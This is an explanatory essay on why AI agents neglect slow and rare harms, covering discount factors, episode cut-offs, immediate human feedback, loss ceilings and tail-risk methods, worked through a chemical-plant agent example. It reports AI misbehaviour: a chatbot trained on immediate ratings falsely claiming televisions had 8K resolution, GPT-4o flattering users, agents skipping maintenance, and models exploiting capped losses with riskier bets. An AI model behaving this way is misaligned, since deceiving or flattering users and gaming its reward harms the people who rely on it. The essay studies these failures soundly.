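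An engineer who cares about the next twenty years may have good reason to train an agent with a much shorter horizon, because a far-sighted agent could learn worse. But in a small data set, a slow, rarely observed harm looks much like noise, and a low discount factor suppresses both.

$\gamma$ can also be read as a survival probability. If every step has a 1% chance of being the last, the expected sum of undiscounted rewards equals the discounted sum with $\gamma=0.99$. If an operator may switch the agent off at any time, discounting makes some sense as a forecast of the agent's own future rewards. But it doesn't justify discounting damage to the soil, because the solvent is still there after the agent is switched off.

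### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

The weights $\gamma^t$ fall by the same percentage with every step, which is why economists call this exponential discounting (computer scientists often say geometric). *AIXIjs* attributes its popularity in reinforcement learning to its simplicity. People seem to discount differently. In their survey of the research, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, describe a strong bias towards the present, together with impatience that declines over longer delays and for larger sums. A common way to model declining impatience is the hyperbolic weight

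$$\frac{1}{1+kt},$$

where $k$ measures how steep the discounting is.

The two shapes lead to different conduct, even when they agree on today's choice. Suppose the plant agent decides now what it will do in ten years, when careless cleaning would again save 10 at once and cost 40 twenty years later. With $k=0.2$ per year, the saving is worth 10/3 = 3.3 today and the cost 40/7 = 5.7, so the agent plans to clean carefully. Ten years later, the saving is worth the full 10 and the cost 40/5 = 8, so the agent drops its plan and lets the solvent seep, although it has learned nothing new. An exponential discounter never reverses itself in this way, because waiting multiplies both values by the same factor. At 10% a year, it would choose the shortcut on both dates.

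Hyperbolic discounting, however, gives more weight to the distant future than exponential discounting does. With $k=0.2$, a harm in a hundred years keeps 4.8% of its weight, compared with 0.007% under exponential discounting at 10% a year.

### Discounting harm to future people

The plant's operator at least discounts a bill of its own. When a harm falls on people who will live later, an agent that discounts gives them less weight because of when they live, and economists have argued about whether that is defensible for almost a century. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and economist, wrote in 1928 that discounting later enjoyments merely because they are later is "ethically indefensible". The formula that now bears his name separates such impatience from a better reason to discount:

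$$\rho=\delta+\eta g$$

The term $\delta$ is the pure rate of time preference, which discounts future effects only because they come later. The other term reflects growth in wealth. If consumption grows at the rate $g$, later people will be richer, and an extra dollar will matter less to them. The number $\eta$ measures how quickly its value falls as consumption rises.

Nicholas Stern, who reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006, set $\delta$ at only 0.1% a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With $\eta=1$ and growth of 1.3%, this gave a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, an American economist who pioneered climate-economy models, objected that the rate should match the returns people demand on their investments. His settings at the time (a $\delta$ of 1.5%, an $\eta$ of 2 and growth of about 2%) gave roughly 5.5%. A harm of 100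 that occurs a century from now counts as 25 today at Stern's rate and 0.47 at Nordhaus's. Much of their disagreement about how fast to cut emissions came from this difference in discount rates.

The plant agent would clean the tanks under either economist's discount rate. The bill of 40 in twenty years is worth 30.3 today at Stern's rate of 1.4% and 13.7 at Nordhaus's 5.5%, and both exceed the saving of 10. The two rates lead to different choices only over longer delays. The shortcut starts to pay at Nordhaus's rate if the bill arrives after more than 26 years, and at Stern's rate after about 100.

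Nordhaus's argument doesn't justify an agent's discount factor, though. He had reasons for his rate, while $\gamma=0.99$ per hourly step is a training setting that happens to imply a far higher one. The wealth term also concerns money, and although a richer person may miss a dollar less, she doesn't obviously suffer less from solvent in her drinking water. An agent with a single discount factor discounts her illness and her lost dollar at the same rate.

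### The end of the episode

An agent that discounts the future still takes account of a harm that is large enough. At 10% a year, a clean-up bill of 1,000 due in twenty years counts as 149 today, which is more than enough to make the agent clean the tanks. But a harm that comes after the end of a training episode counts for nothing, however large it is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a finite horizon as a set of weights that drop to zero, so that the agent "does not care what happens after time step m".

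Here is what a cost of 40 is worth today under four rules:

| Rule | Due in 6 months | Due in 20 years | Due in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2% a year | 39.6 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Exponential, 10% a year | 38.1 | 5.9 | 0.003 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 per year | 36.4 | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| No discount, episode ends after 1 year | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The episode rule is the most far-sighted of the four for the first year and the least afterwards. It also counts less of the future as the episode goes on. Suppose servicing a pump costs 3 and then saves 0.2 a day. On day 10 of a thirty-day episode, twenty days remain, so the service saves 4 and is worth doing. On day 20 it would save only 2. An agent that can see the date will learn to skip this service in the second half of the month, and it may keep doing so when the operator lets it run all year.

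Adding an estimate of later rewards can soften the cut-off, but the agent has to learn that estimate from its training runs. If no run lasted long enough for anyone to dig up the soil, the agent will value a yard with solvent under it as highly as a clean one.

A longer episode costs more computing time and, in the physical world, more waiting. Hardly anyone can afford to let an agent run a plant for twenty years to see what the ground looks like at the end. (Some researchers would keep the cut-off even if they could extend it, because an agent to which later events don't matter has less reason to scheme about them.)

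### Ratings on the spot

Chatbots often learn from feedback given within minutes of an answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers or choose the better of two, and the model is trained to give the kind of answer they prefer more often. People usually give this feedback before the user has acted on the advice.

A careful rater does think about the future, and asks whether the advice will work out. Her rating then rests on a forecast, and the model may find it easier to influence her forecast than to improve the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this into symbols. They take the user's true utility to be a discounted sum of what happens to her after the conversation. Write $EU(s,z)$ for the expected value of that sum if the world is in state $s$ and the conversation has left the user in state of mind $z$. The two kinds of feedback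 then estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot|z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

In the foresight version, $s$ comes from the user's beliefs $b$, which depend on what the chatbot told her. In the hindsight version, $s$ comes from a model of the world, $P^W$, that does not take the conversation as input. A chatbot can raise the foresight value by making the user too optimistic, but this does not change the hindsight value. The world model may well be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by making it less accurate.

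Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, such as televisions, while the customer had to ask. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper suitable product was available. The researchers trained small open models as the chatbot, and a larger language model played the customer. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had bought something and found out whether it met her needs.

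When a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. In one exchange, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

The researchers then gave both kinds of chatbot to 200 people.

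| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots look equally good if only the first row is considered. The comparison is fairly strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, since both chatbots started from the same model and learned by the same method. It is weaker evidence about slow harm, because the 8K resolution was already missing at the time of purchase and the chatbot had that information on file. Hindsight therefore revealed the lie almost immediately. The solvent case requires a simulator that can predict what will happen to the soil over twenty years, and Liang and colleagues say that long, many-staged chains of cause and effect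 will need a more elaborate method than theirs.

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which by the company's own count had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them on to impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

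According to OpenAI's longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the clicks probably amplified the shift. The episode is plausibly a case of short-sighted training, but it is not a clean test because nobody outside the company can separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

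Before launching the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The user test measured what people liked at the time, as the training signal had, so it could not catch what the training had got wrong.

Harm that builds up over months or years is harder to demonstrate. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, Google, 2026) argues that current training rests on the assumption that what users prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them and society. The paper calls the neglect of whatever this assumption misses "alignment myopia", and collects evidence in four areas: thinking skills, relationships, emotional well-being, and people's sense of identity and agency. In each area, a benefit that users notice at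 once, and therefore reward, may come with a harm that they notice late or never. A year-long study of cancer specialists found early productivity gains alongside a gradual loss of expertise. Other studies link flattering chatbots to a lower willingness to repair relationships after a quarrel.

Some of the harm falls on other people. If users get answers on demand instead of working things out and writing them down, they may add less to the shared knowledge that everyone uses, including the developers of later models. A user's rating would not reflect this harm even if she gave it ten years later, because little of it falls on her.

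Denton and colleagues synthesize other people's studies and ran no experiment of their own. They also say that training methods are not the only cause of these harms. A chatbot that saves effort would presumably weaken some skills however its developer had trained it, as calculators did. Some long-run effects are also good. The paper cites evidence that companion chatbots reduce chronic loneliness in people who already have a moderate social network, and that carefully designed tutoring systems improve learning. The synthesis supports the conclusion that good long-run effects cannot be distinguished from bad ones by immediate ratings. Nobody has measured how much of the harm a different training signal would prevent.

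A longer horizon would not be enough by itself either. Denton and colleagues write that the designers of recommender systems turned to long-term measures after noticing that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests. Most chose retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. This objective was long-term but still narrow, because a person addicted to a service also keeps coming back.

Long-run effects are also hard to measure. Diaries and panel studies can follow users for months, but they are expensive, and it is difficult to trace a change in someone's life to one behavior of one model. The results also arrive late, when the model studied may no longer exist. The cancer study took a year, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year.

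### How patient are language models?

Nobody sets a discount factor for a finished language model's preferences, but the model may have picked up some attitude to time from its training text or training rewards. Researchers have tried to measure that attitude with the questions psychologists ask people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which the model was indifferent. A model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,250 in a year, for instance, gives money in a year a weight of 0.8.

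The weights GPT-4o gave to future money closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better in larger models, though the main analysis excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to yield a curve. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve doesn't establish that, because the weight on the next few years depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbola with $k=10$ per year leaves money a year away with 9% of its value, while exponential discounting at 10% leaves it with 91%.

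Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured how steeply language models discount delayed rewards. They used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, and calculated a daily discount rate, $k$, from the answers. The human comparison group had a $k$ of 0.013, which makes $100 in thirty days worth about $72 today. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a $k$ of 0.0025, and the versions of Claude and Gemini they tested had a $k$ of 0.0016. At those rates, the same $100 is worth $93 to $95. On this questionnaire, the models look several times more patient than people.

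That patience proved unreliable when the researchers tested Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B more closely. They varied the later sum, which had previously been fixed, until the model changed its answer, up to a limit of twenty times the immediate sum. The 4B model now had a median $k$ of 0.018, which is less patient than the human group, and its discount rates varied wildly from one question to the next. When it had to reason before answering, it often refused to wait for any sum offered, and preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. The 8B model, playing a person addicted to heroin, once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 that it could have had immediately, and explained that waiting might help with impulse control.

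*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports similar problems in a wider range of models. A model that discounts the future in any sensible way should become more likely to wait as the premium for waiting grows relative to the delay. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before they answer, did not do this consistently.

Wording also matters. Mazyaki and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think of the future, so an operator can probably make a model more or less patient with a sentence. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead changed a model's internal activity. They traced the preference between short-term and long-term answers in one version of Qwen3-4B to the middle and upper layers of its network, then added a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity of one layer as the model ran.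 This roughly tripled the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one. Stronger changes degraded the text, and the researchers call their evidence suggestive.

Their largest experiment asked a question that had a right answer instead of one that depended on preference. Thirty models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and most of the prompts gave a deadline for the result to count. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, chose the smaller sum in 95 to 100% of these cases. The version of Qwen3-4B whose internals the researchers had studied chose it about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option came first.

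Even the good scores call for some caution. The Claude models seemed to follow a crude rule of taking the early money whenever the deadline was under ten years. When the prompt gave no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time if it came second and 17% if it came first. The model preferred whichever option came second, and averaging the two orders makes this look like a mild preference for the long term.

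### From answers to conduct

Even a model's stable answers about money may not predict what it does as an agent. Mazeika and colleagues compared models' fitted utilities with their replies to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance, but naming a painting is still an answer rather than an action. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that stated preferences often diverge from behaviour, in language models as in people. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) suggests that models might inherit this gap by learning from text in which people profess one thing and do another, so a model may state a principle when asked an abstract question but compromise on it in a concrete case.

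Both works deal with preferences in general. The obvious way to test patience specifically would be to have a model run a plant for many years in simulation, then compare how it treats the tanks with how it answers the questionnaire. Rios-Sialer and colleagues list such agentic settings as future work.

An agent's answers to the questionnaire will probably be a poor match for what it does at the plant. In the questionnaire, the later sum appears in the same sentence as the earlier one, but at the plant no one mentions the clean-up bill, so the agent has to think of it itself. The money in the questionnaire also belongs to nobody in particular, and an agent could be patient about its own money and still be indifferent to the neighbours' drinking water.

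The experiment with deadlines hints that the deadline an agent is given might decide the matter instead. With no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 took the ten-year option 94% of the time, whichever order the options came in. When the prompt said that results would be judged after one, two or five years, it never took that option. GPT-5.4 behaved almost the same way. This was the correct response in the experiment, since the long-term money would have come too late. But an operator who plans to sell the plant in five years, and tells its agent to minimize costs until then, sets the same kind of deadline. If the agent responds as these models did, the preference for long-term gains that it shows without a deadline will not lead it to protect the soil.

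## Why are rare disasters left out of the reckoning?

Maximizing expected utility seems to rule out neglecting rare disasters, since an event a thousand times rarer than another but a thousand times worse counts just as much. At the chemical plant, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 50,000 is an expected loss of 50, which outweighs the 10 saved by not testing the safety valve. The plant agent skipped the test only because its utility function left out every outcome less likely than 1 in 100, and few designers would write such a rule on purpose.

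That is true of the formula, but someone has to supply the probability of 1 in 1,000, the loss of 50,000 and the idea that an explosion could happen. An agent that learns from experience may never have experienced an explosion. An agent that can lose only a limited amount won't count the full 50,000. And if nobody thought of explosions, the calculation won't include them.

### Disasters that never came up in training

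Suppose the agent practises skipping the test in 500 simulated years. The chance of no explosions is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. In that case every trial returns a gain of 10, and the agent has no evidence that skipping the test can cause a loss. There is a 30% chance of exactly one explosion, which makes the average loss per year 50,000/500 = 100, twice the true figure. The remaining 9% of cases have more than one explosion.

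These estimates average to the correct 50 across many agents, but each agent has to act on its own estimate. If a thousand plants each trained an agent this way, roughly 600 of the agents would skip the test.

More trials help only slowly, because the agent needs about 3,000 simulated years for a 95% chance of encountering even one explosion, and many more to learn how often explosions happen. As an agent is used more widely, rare events also become more likely to occur in use than in testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that one prompt in a hundred million leads to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred. The agent can keep learning after deployment, but at the plant it would learn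 from an explosion only after one had happened, at a loss of 50,000.

A designer who already suspects the valve can use importance sampling, which means simulating stuck valves more often than they occur and then giving each one less weight to compensate. This technique requires knowing which conditions lead to failure. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

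### Losses with a ceiling

Even an agent that knows the exact odds will undercount a disaster if it cannot lose the full amount. If it can lose at most 5,000, it counts the explosion as an expected loss of 5 instead of 50. Skipping the test then appears to gain 5, when its true expected value is −40.

Engineers sometimes impose such a ceiling for convenience. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program treated every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This made it easier to train one design on many games, but the program couldn't tell a small loss from a large one. A ceiling can also arise unintentionally, when an agent has to stop once its resources run out.

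Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse this second case. Their agent has a budget $b$, which might be money or a user's patience. Every reward changes the budget, and the agent must stop for good when the budget reaches zero. Losses beyond that point never enter the agent's total, so instead of the reward $R(Y)$ for an outcome $Y$, it effectively maximizes the clipped reward

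$$\tilde R(Y,b)=\max\big(-b,\,R(Y)\big).$$

Their example is an AI assistant whose user can end up satisfied (worth 10), neutral (1), dissatisfied (−20) or very dissatisfied (−100). The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one that goes into great depth. It has one round left and a budget of 10.

| Action | What may happen | True expected reward | Expected clipped reward |
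|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The clip turns both −20 and −100 into −10. Both failures then count the same, so only their frequency matters, and the extreme answer fails half as often. Its expected reward rises from 4.5 to 9, while that of the moderate answer rises only from 7 to 8, because the clip removes more of the larger loss. With one round left, the extreme answer has the higher expected reward at any budget below 50.

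Increasing the penalty for the disaster has no effect. If the designer lowers the reward for a very dissatisfied user from −100 to −1,000,000, the assistant still counts −10. The designer can instead make another action more attractive. Assuming that designers can reward outcomes but not actions, Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this can always rule out a particular bad outcome if the other action shares no possible outcomes with the dangerous one. The moderate answer doesn't qualify, because a bonus for satisfied users would also raise the value of the extreme answer. Asking for more detail does qualify, and a bonus of just over 8 for a neutral user makes the assistant ask, which is safe but leaves the user without an answer.

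### How the horizon changes the appetite for risk

With several rounds left, the agent also has a future to protect. If $v_t(b)$ is the value of having budget $b$ at round $t$, then

$$v_t(b)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde R(Y,b)\big]}_{\text{limited liability}}+\underbrace{\sum_{b'>0}P(b'\mid b)\,v_{t+1}(b')}_{\text{survival}}.$$

The limited-liability term is the clipped reward of the current round, and it favours gambles. The survival term favours caution because it sums the value of later rounds only over budgets $b'$ above zero, since an agent that has run out earns nothing more. In the last round the survival term is zero, so an agent with a small budget gambles. Far from the end, the survival term outweighs the limited-liability term.

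For the assistant with a budget of 10, the extreme answer is worth 8 more in the current round than a request for detail, but it carries a 5% risk of losing the rest of the conversation. If the rest were worth $V$ whatever the budget, asking would be better once $0.05V$ exceeded 8, or $V$ exceeded 160, which is about 23 rounds at 7 each. The assistant actually switches later because a satisfied user also leaves it with a larger budget. Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed the best policy exactly and found that the assistant stopped choosing the extreme answer at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds.

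A long horizon can also make the agent too careful. With a small budget and many rounds left, the assistant asks vague questions worth 1 each, although a moderate answer would be worth 7 on average. It reliably gives the moderate answer only when its budget is large, because the ceiling then no longer matters and ruin is unlikely.

The same reasoning applies to the valve. Suppose the operator owns 5,000 and expects to earn 500 a year, undiscounted, for as long as it stays in business. An explosion would cost it the 5,000 and all its later earnings $V$, so testing the valve pays if

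$$\frac{5{,}000+V}{1{,}000}>10,$$

or $V$ above 5,000. An agent that looks more than ten years ahead tests the valve, and an agent that looks only to the end of the year skips the test. A short horizon therefore does more than hide the clean-up bill in twenty years. It also makes the agent readier to risk an explosion this year. But the far-sighted agent is protecting the operator's earnings and nothing else. It would take exactly the same care if the explosion cost 5 million instead of 50,000.

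Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models, all now superseded, on a small gamble. The player starts with $1 and has three rounds. A silver coin always pays $1, a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal odds, and the game ends when the money runs out. The golden coin's average payoff is zero, but if a player who ends below zero owes nothing, starting with it gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. In a ten-round game, silver is the better start.

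Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver both times, and so did the reasoning models in the short game when the prompt told them to answer fast. This pattern suggests that better planners are better at exploiting a ceiling on their losses. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is thin. One answer also doesn't support the explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a loss would leave it with −$9, and if it really owed that money, the golden coin would have been a bad bet.

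### Operators who cannot pay

Economists have studied the same ceiling in accident law. In 1986, Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School analysed a situation he called the judgment-proof problem, in which someone can cause more harm than they can pay for. If a company has assets of 5,000, a court may order it to pay 50,000 for an explosion but can collect only 5,000. The company therefore compares an expected payment of 5 with the 10 it costs to test the valve. Raising the damages doesn't change this comparison, just as a larger penalty made no difference to the assistant. Shavell concluded that such parties take too little care, engage too readily in dangerous activities and have little reason to buy liability insurance.

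Who bears the uncounted loss depends on whose losses are capped. If the agent's score counts losses only up to 5,000 but the operator has to pay the full 50,000, the agent harms the operator it works for. If the operator is also judgment-proof and can pay only 5,000, the agent does exactly what the operator wants, and the victims bear the other 45,000.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that operators may also leave tail risk to others because checking an agent's work is expensive. On their account, the cost of handing a task to an agent keeps falling, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time. Beyond some point, it becomes rational for a firm to deploy agents without verifying their work. The firm keeps the gains, and the rest of society carries most of the risk of a large failure. Such a firm has no reason to find out the odds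 of that failure, unlike Shavell's company, which knows the odds but can't pay for the damage. The model is theoretical, so it explains why a firm might behave this way but doesn't establish how many do. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear tail risks, but by Shavell's reasoning these would work only up to the value of a firm's assets.

### Outcomes nobody listed

Engineers often attribute "black swans" (rare, extremely harmful events) to changes in the world since they built their system. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, point out that such events can also occur in an unchanging world if people misjudge how likely or how bad they are. Their central case is an event that people think is impossible, though it occasionally happens, and whose consequences are worse than people imagine.

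If an outcome has a probability of zero in the agent's model, it adds nothing to expected utility, no matter how bad the designers would consider it. Extra training doesn't help in that case, because a simulator that doesn't model pressure won't produce an explosion however many trials the agent runs.

At the plant, milder errors are enough to make an agent skip the test. Skipping it breaks even at an explosion risk of 1 in 5,000. A designer who believes that the risk is 1 in 10,000, or that the loss from an explosion would be only 5,000, will build an agent that skips the test and will consider it prudent. Errors in probability can matter even when every reward is correct. Lee and colleagues prove that distorted probabilities can change the best plan in a problem with as few as three states and two steps.

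But people misjudge rare events in both directions. In an example from the same paper, someone has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and can buy insurance for 15. The expected loss is only 10, yet the psychological model that Lee and colleagues use predicts that most people will pay. In experiments by Ralph Hertwig and colleagues in 2004, people gave rare events too much weight when they were told the odds and too little when they had to learn the odds from experience. A designer who reads an accident report is like the people who were told the odds. A designer who has run the plant for ten years without an accident is like those who learned from experience, and so is an agent trained by trial and error.

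### Averaging over the worst cases

Some researchers try to make agents more careful by replacing the average over all outcomes with an average over the worst ones. The usual measure is conditional value at risk. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, define it for a loss $X$ and a level $\alpha$ as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 q_u(X)\,du,$$

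where $q_u(X)$ is the $u$-quantile, the smallest loss that $X$ stays at or below with probability at least $u$. In words, it is the average loss in the worst $1-\alpha$ of cases.

If the valve test is skipped, the worst 1% of years ($\alpha=0.99$) consists of the 0.1% with an explosion and another 0.9% in which nothing happens. The average loss over these years is 0.1 × 50,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 5,000, or 4,990 after subtracting the saving of 10, so an agent that minimizes this measure tests the valve. Before subtracting the saving, the measure is 50,000 at $\alpha=0.999$, where the worst cases are all explosions, and 50 at $\alpha=0$, where it equals the ordinary mean.

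Value at risk is the quantile itself. At 99% it is 0 for the skipped test, because 99.9% of years pass without an explosion, so an agent that relied on it would ignore the explosion. Conditional value at risk is often described as the average of all losses at or above the quantile, but this is correct only for losses that vary continuously. Here the quantile is 0 and every year's loss is at or above it, so averaging them includes every year and gives 50.

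Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, can compensate for a cap on an agent's losses. For an agent that can lose at most 5,000, it is 500 at the 99% level, far more than the 10 the agent would save. But the estimate leaves out any disaster that is missing from the sample. If 500 trials contain no explosion, the estimated loss is 0 at every level $\alpha$.

The extra caution can make the agent give up large gains to avoid small expected losses. At the 99% level, an explosion counts a hundred times as much as in the ordinary average, so the agent refuses the saving of 10 unless the explosion risk is below 1 in 500,000. Just above that level, it turns down 10 to avoid an expected loss of about 0.1. The measure also leaves out the other 99% of cases. An agent that minimizes conditional value at risk would rather do nothing than follow a plan that earns 1,000 in 99 years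 out of a hundred and loses 1 in the remaining year. Designers can instead have the agent maximize the average reward within a limit on the risk measure, but someone still has to choose the limit.

### Guessing the shape of the tail

Even when disasters occur in the sample, an agent has few of them to learn from. Davar and colleagues trained agents at the 99.8% level on batches of 2,000 simulated runs, of which only four fall in the worst 0.2%. With so few runs, the changes an agent makes to its behaviour mostly reflect chance.

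Their remedy comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that insurers and flood engineers use to estimate events larger than any on record. It relies on a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold $u$ roughly follow one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distributions. Each curve has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, and a larger $\xi$ means a fatter tail, with more very large losses. The method fits the curve to the moderately large losses, which are more plentiful, and extends it to the rare ones:

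$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right),\qquad s=\frac{P(X>u)}{1-\alpha}.$$

(The formula holds for $\xi$ between 0 and 1. At $\xi\ge 1$ the average loss in the tail is infinite.)

Davar and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the best policy. The agent approached it faster with the extreme-value estimate than with the plain average of the worst runs, and the advantage grew as the tail became fatter. They also tested both methods on the problem of a stock-option seller who must decide how much protection to buy against large price moves. The extreme-value method made much smaller errors, especially with only 1,000 simulated price paths, although neither method reached the exact optimum. In both tasks, the policy had a single adjustable number.

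In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extended the method to neural networks. Their networks trade a stock to offset the losses of an option seller, in a simulated market with rare upward jumps. They trained one network with the extreme-value estimate and another with the plain average of the worst cases. They then tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 from the 0.1% in which the option pays out most.

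| Loss left after hedging | Plain average of worst cases | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The improvement on the extreme paths was large, and results in ordinary markets were no worse on average. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that overall risk did not necessarily fall by as much, because they selected those paths for being extreme. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the two methods ended with about the same conditional value at risk.

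The accuracy of such estimates depends on the value of $\xi$, which the agent has to infer from losses that were not disasters. Suppose a tenth of all losses exceed 100, the scale is 50 and the agent wants the average of the worst 1 in 1,000. With $\xi=0.4$ the formula gives about 1,290, and with $\xi=0.8$ about 12,480. The threshold is also hard to choose. If it is too low, the curve describes ordinary losses instead of the tail, and if it is too high, few observations remain to fit. Davar and colleagues let an algorithm choose among thresholds that leave about 40 to 420 of the 2,000 runs.

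A curve can also fit a sample perfectly and still miss a kind of disaster absent from it. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a forecasting method that Erik Jones and colleagues published in 2025. The method scores each test prompt by how close the model came to failing, then extends a straight line through the highest scores to predict the worst case among many more prompts. On real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated how bad the worst case would be for all eleven language models they tried.

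They then fine-tuned the models, rather than changing the forecast, so that the line predicted the models' worst failures more accurately. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 for a model that had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. The worst failures also became less severe in both cases. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to leading systems.

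Forecast accuracy alone would have been a poor target, because the risk could rise even as the forecasts improved. In one run without a safeguard against raising the risk, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

These methods don't work on the plant's explosion record, because 500 trials without an explosion provide no tail to extrapolate from. The engineers could instead record the peak pressure in each trial and extrapolate from the near misses. That would probably work for explosions that begin with ordinary pressure surges, but it would miss the risk of a valve corroding shut if every valve in the trials was new.

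## What happens when many agents each count only their own payoff?

So far the plant agent has acted alone. When agents share a road, lake or server, they can do harm even if each correctly foresees everything that matters to its principal. Each agent's choice harms the others slightly, none of them counts that harm, and every principal may end up worse off than if all the agents had limited their use.

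### Two roads

The simplest case goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Thousands of drivers want to get from one town to another, and each has a navigation agent that minimizes that driver's own travel time. A wide road always takes one hour. A narrow road takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the fraction of drivers who use it. Since $x$ can't exceed 1, the narrow road is never slower, so every agent chooses it and every trip takes an hour.

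The average trip takes

$$x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1$$

hours, which is lowest at $x=1/2$, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then arrive after 30 minutes and the other half still need an hour, so nobody is worse off than before. But the split doesn't last, because any agent on the wide road can save its driver half an hour by switching.

A driver who joins the narrow road spends $x$ hours on it and slows down everyone else there, which adds up to another $x$ hours. The agent counts only half of the full cost of $2x$. (Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the other half.)

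Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that in any network where delays rise linearly with traffic, self-interested routing leads to an average travel time at most 4/3 of the best possible. The ratio can be much higher when delays rise steeply. For example, if agents choose between a road that always takes one hour and a narrow road that takes $x^{10}$ hours when a fraction $x$ of them use it, self-interested agents average one hour, while the best split averages about 17 minutes.

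### A lake for five agents

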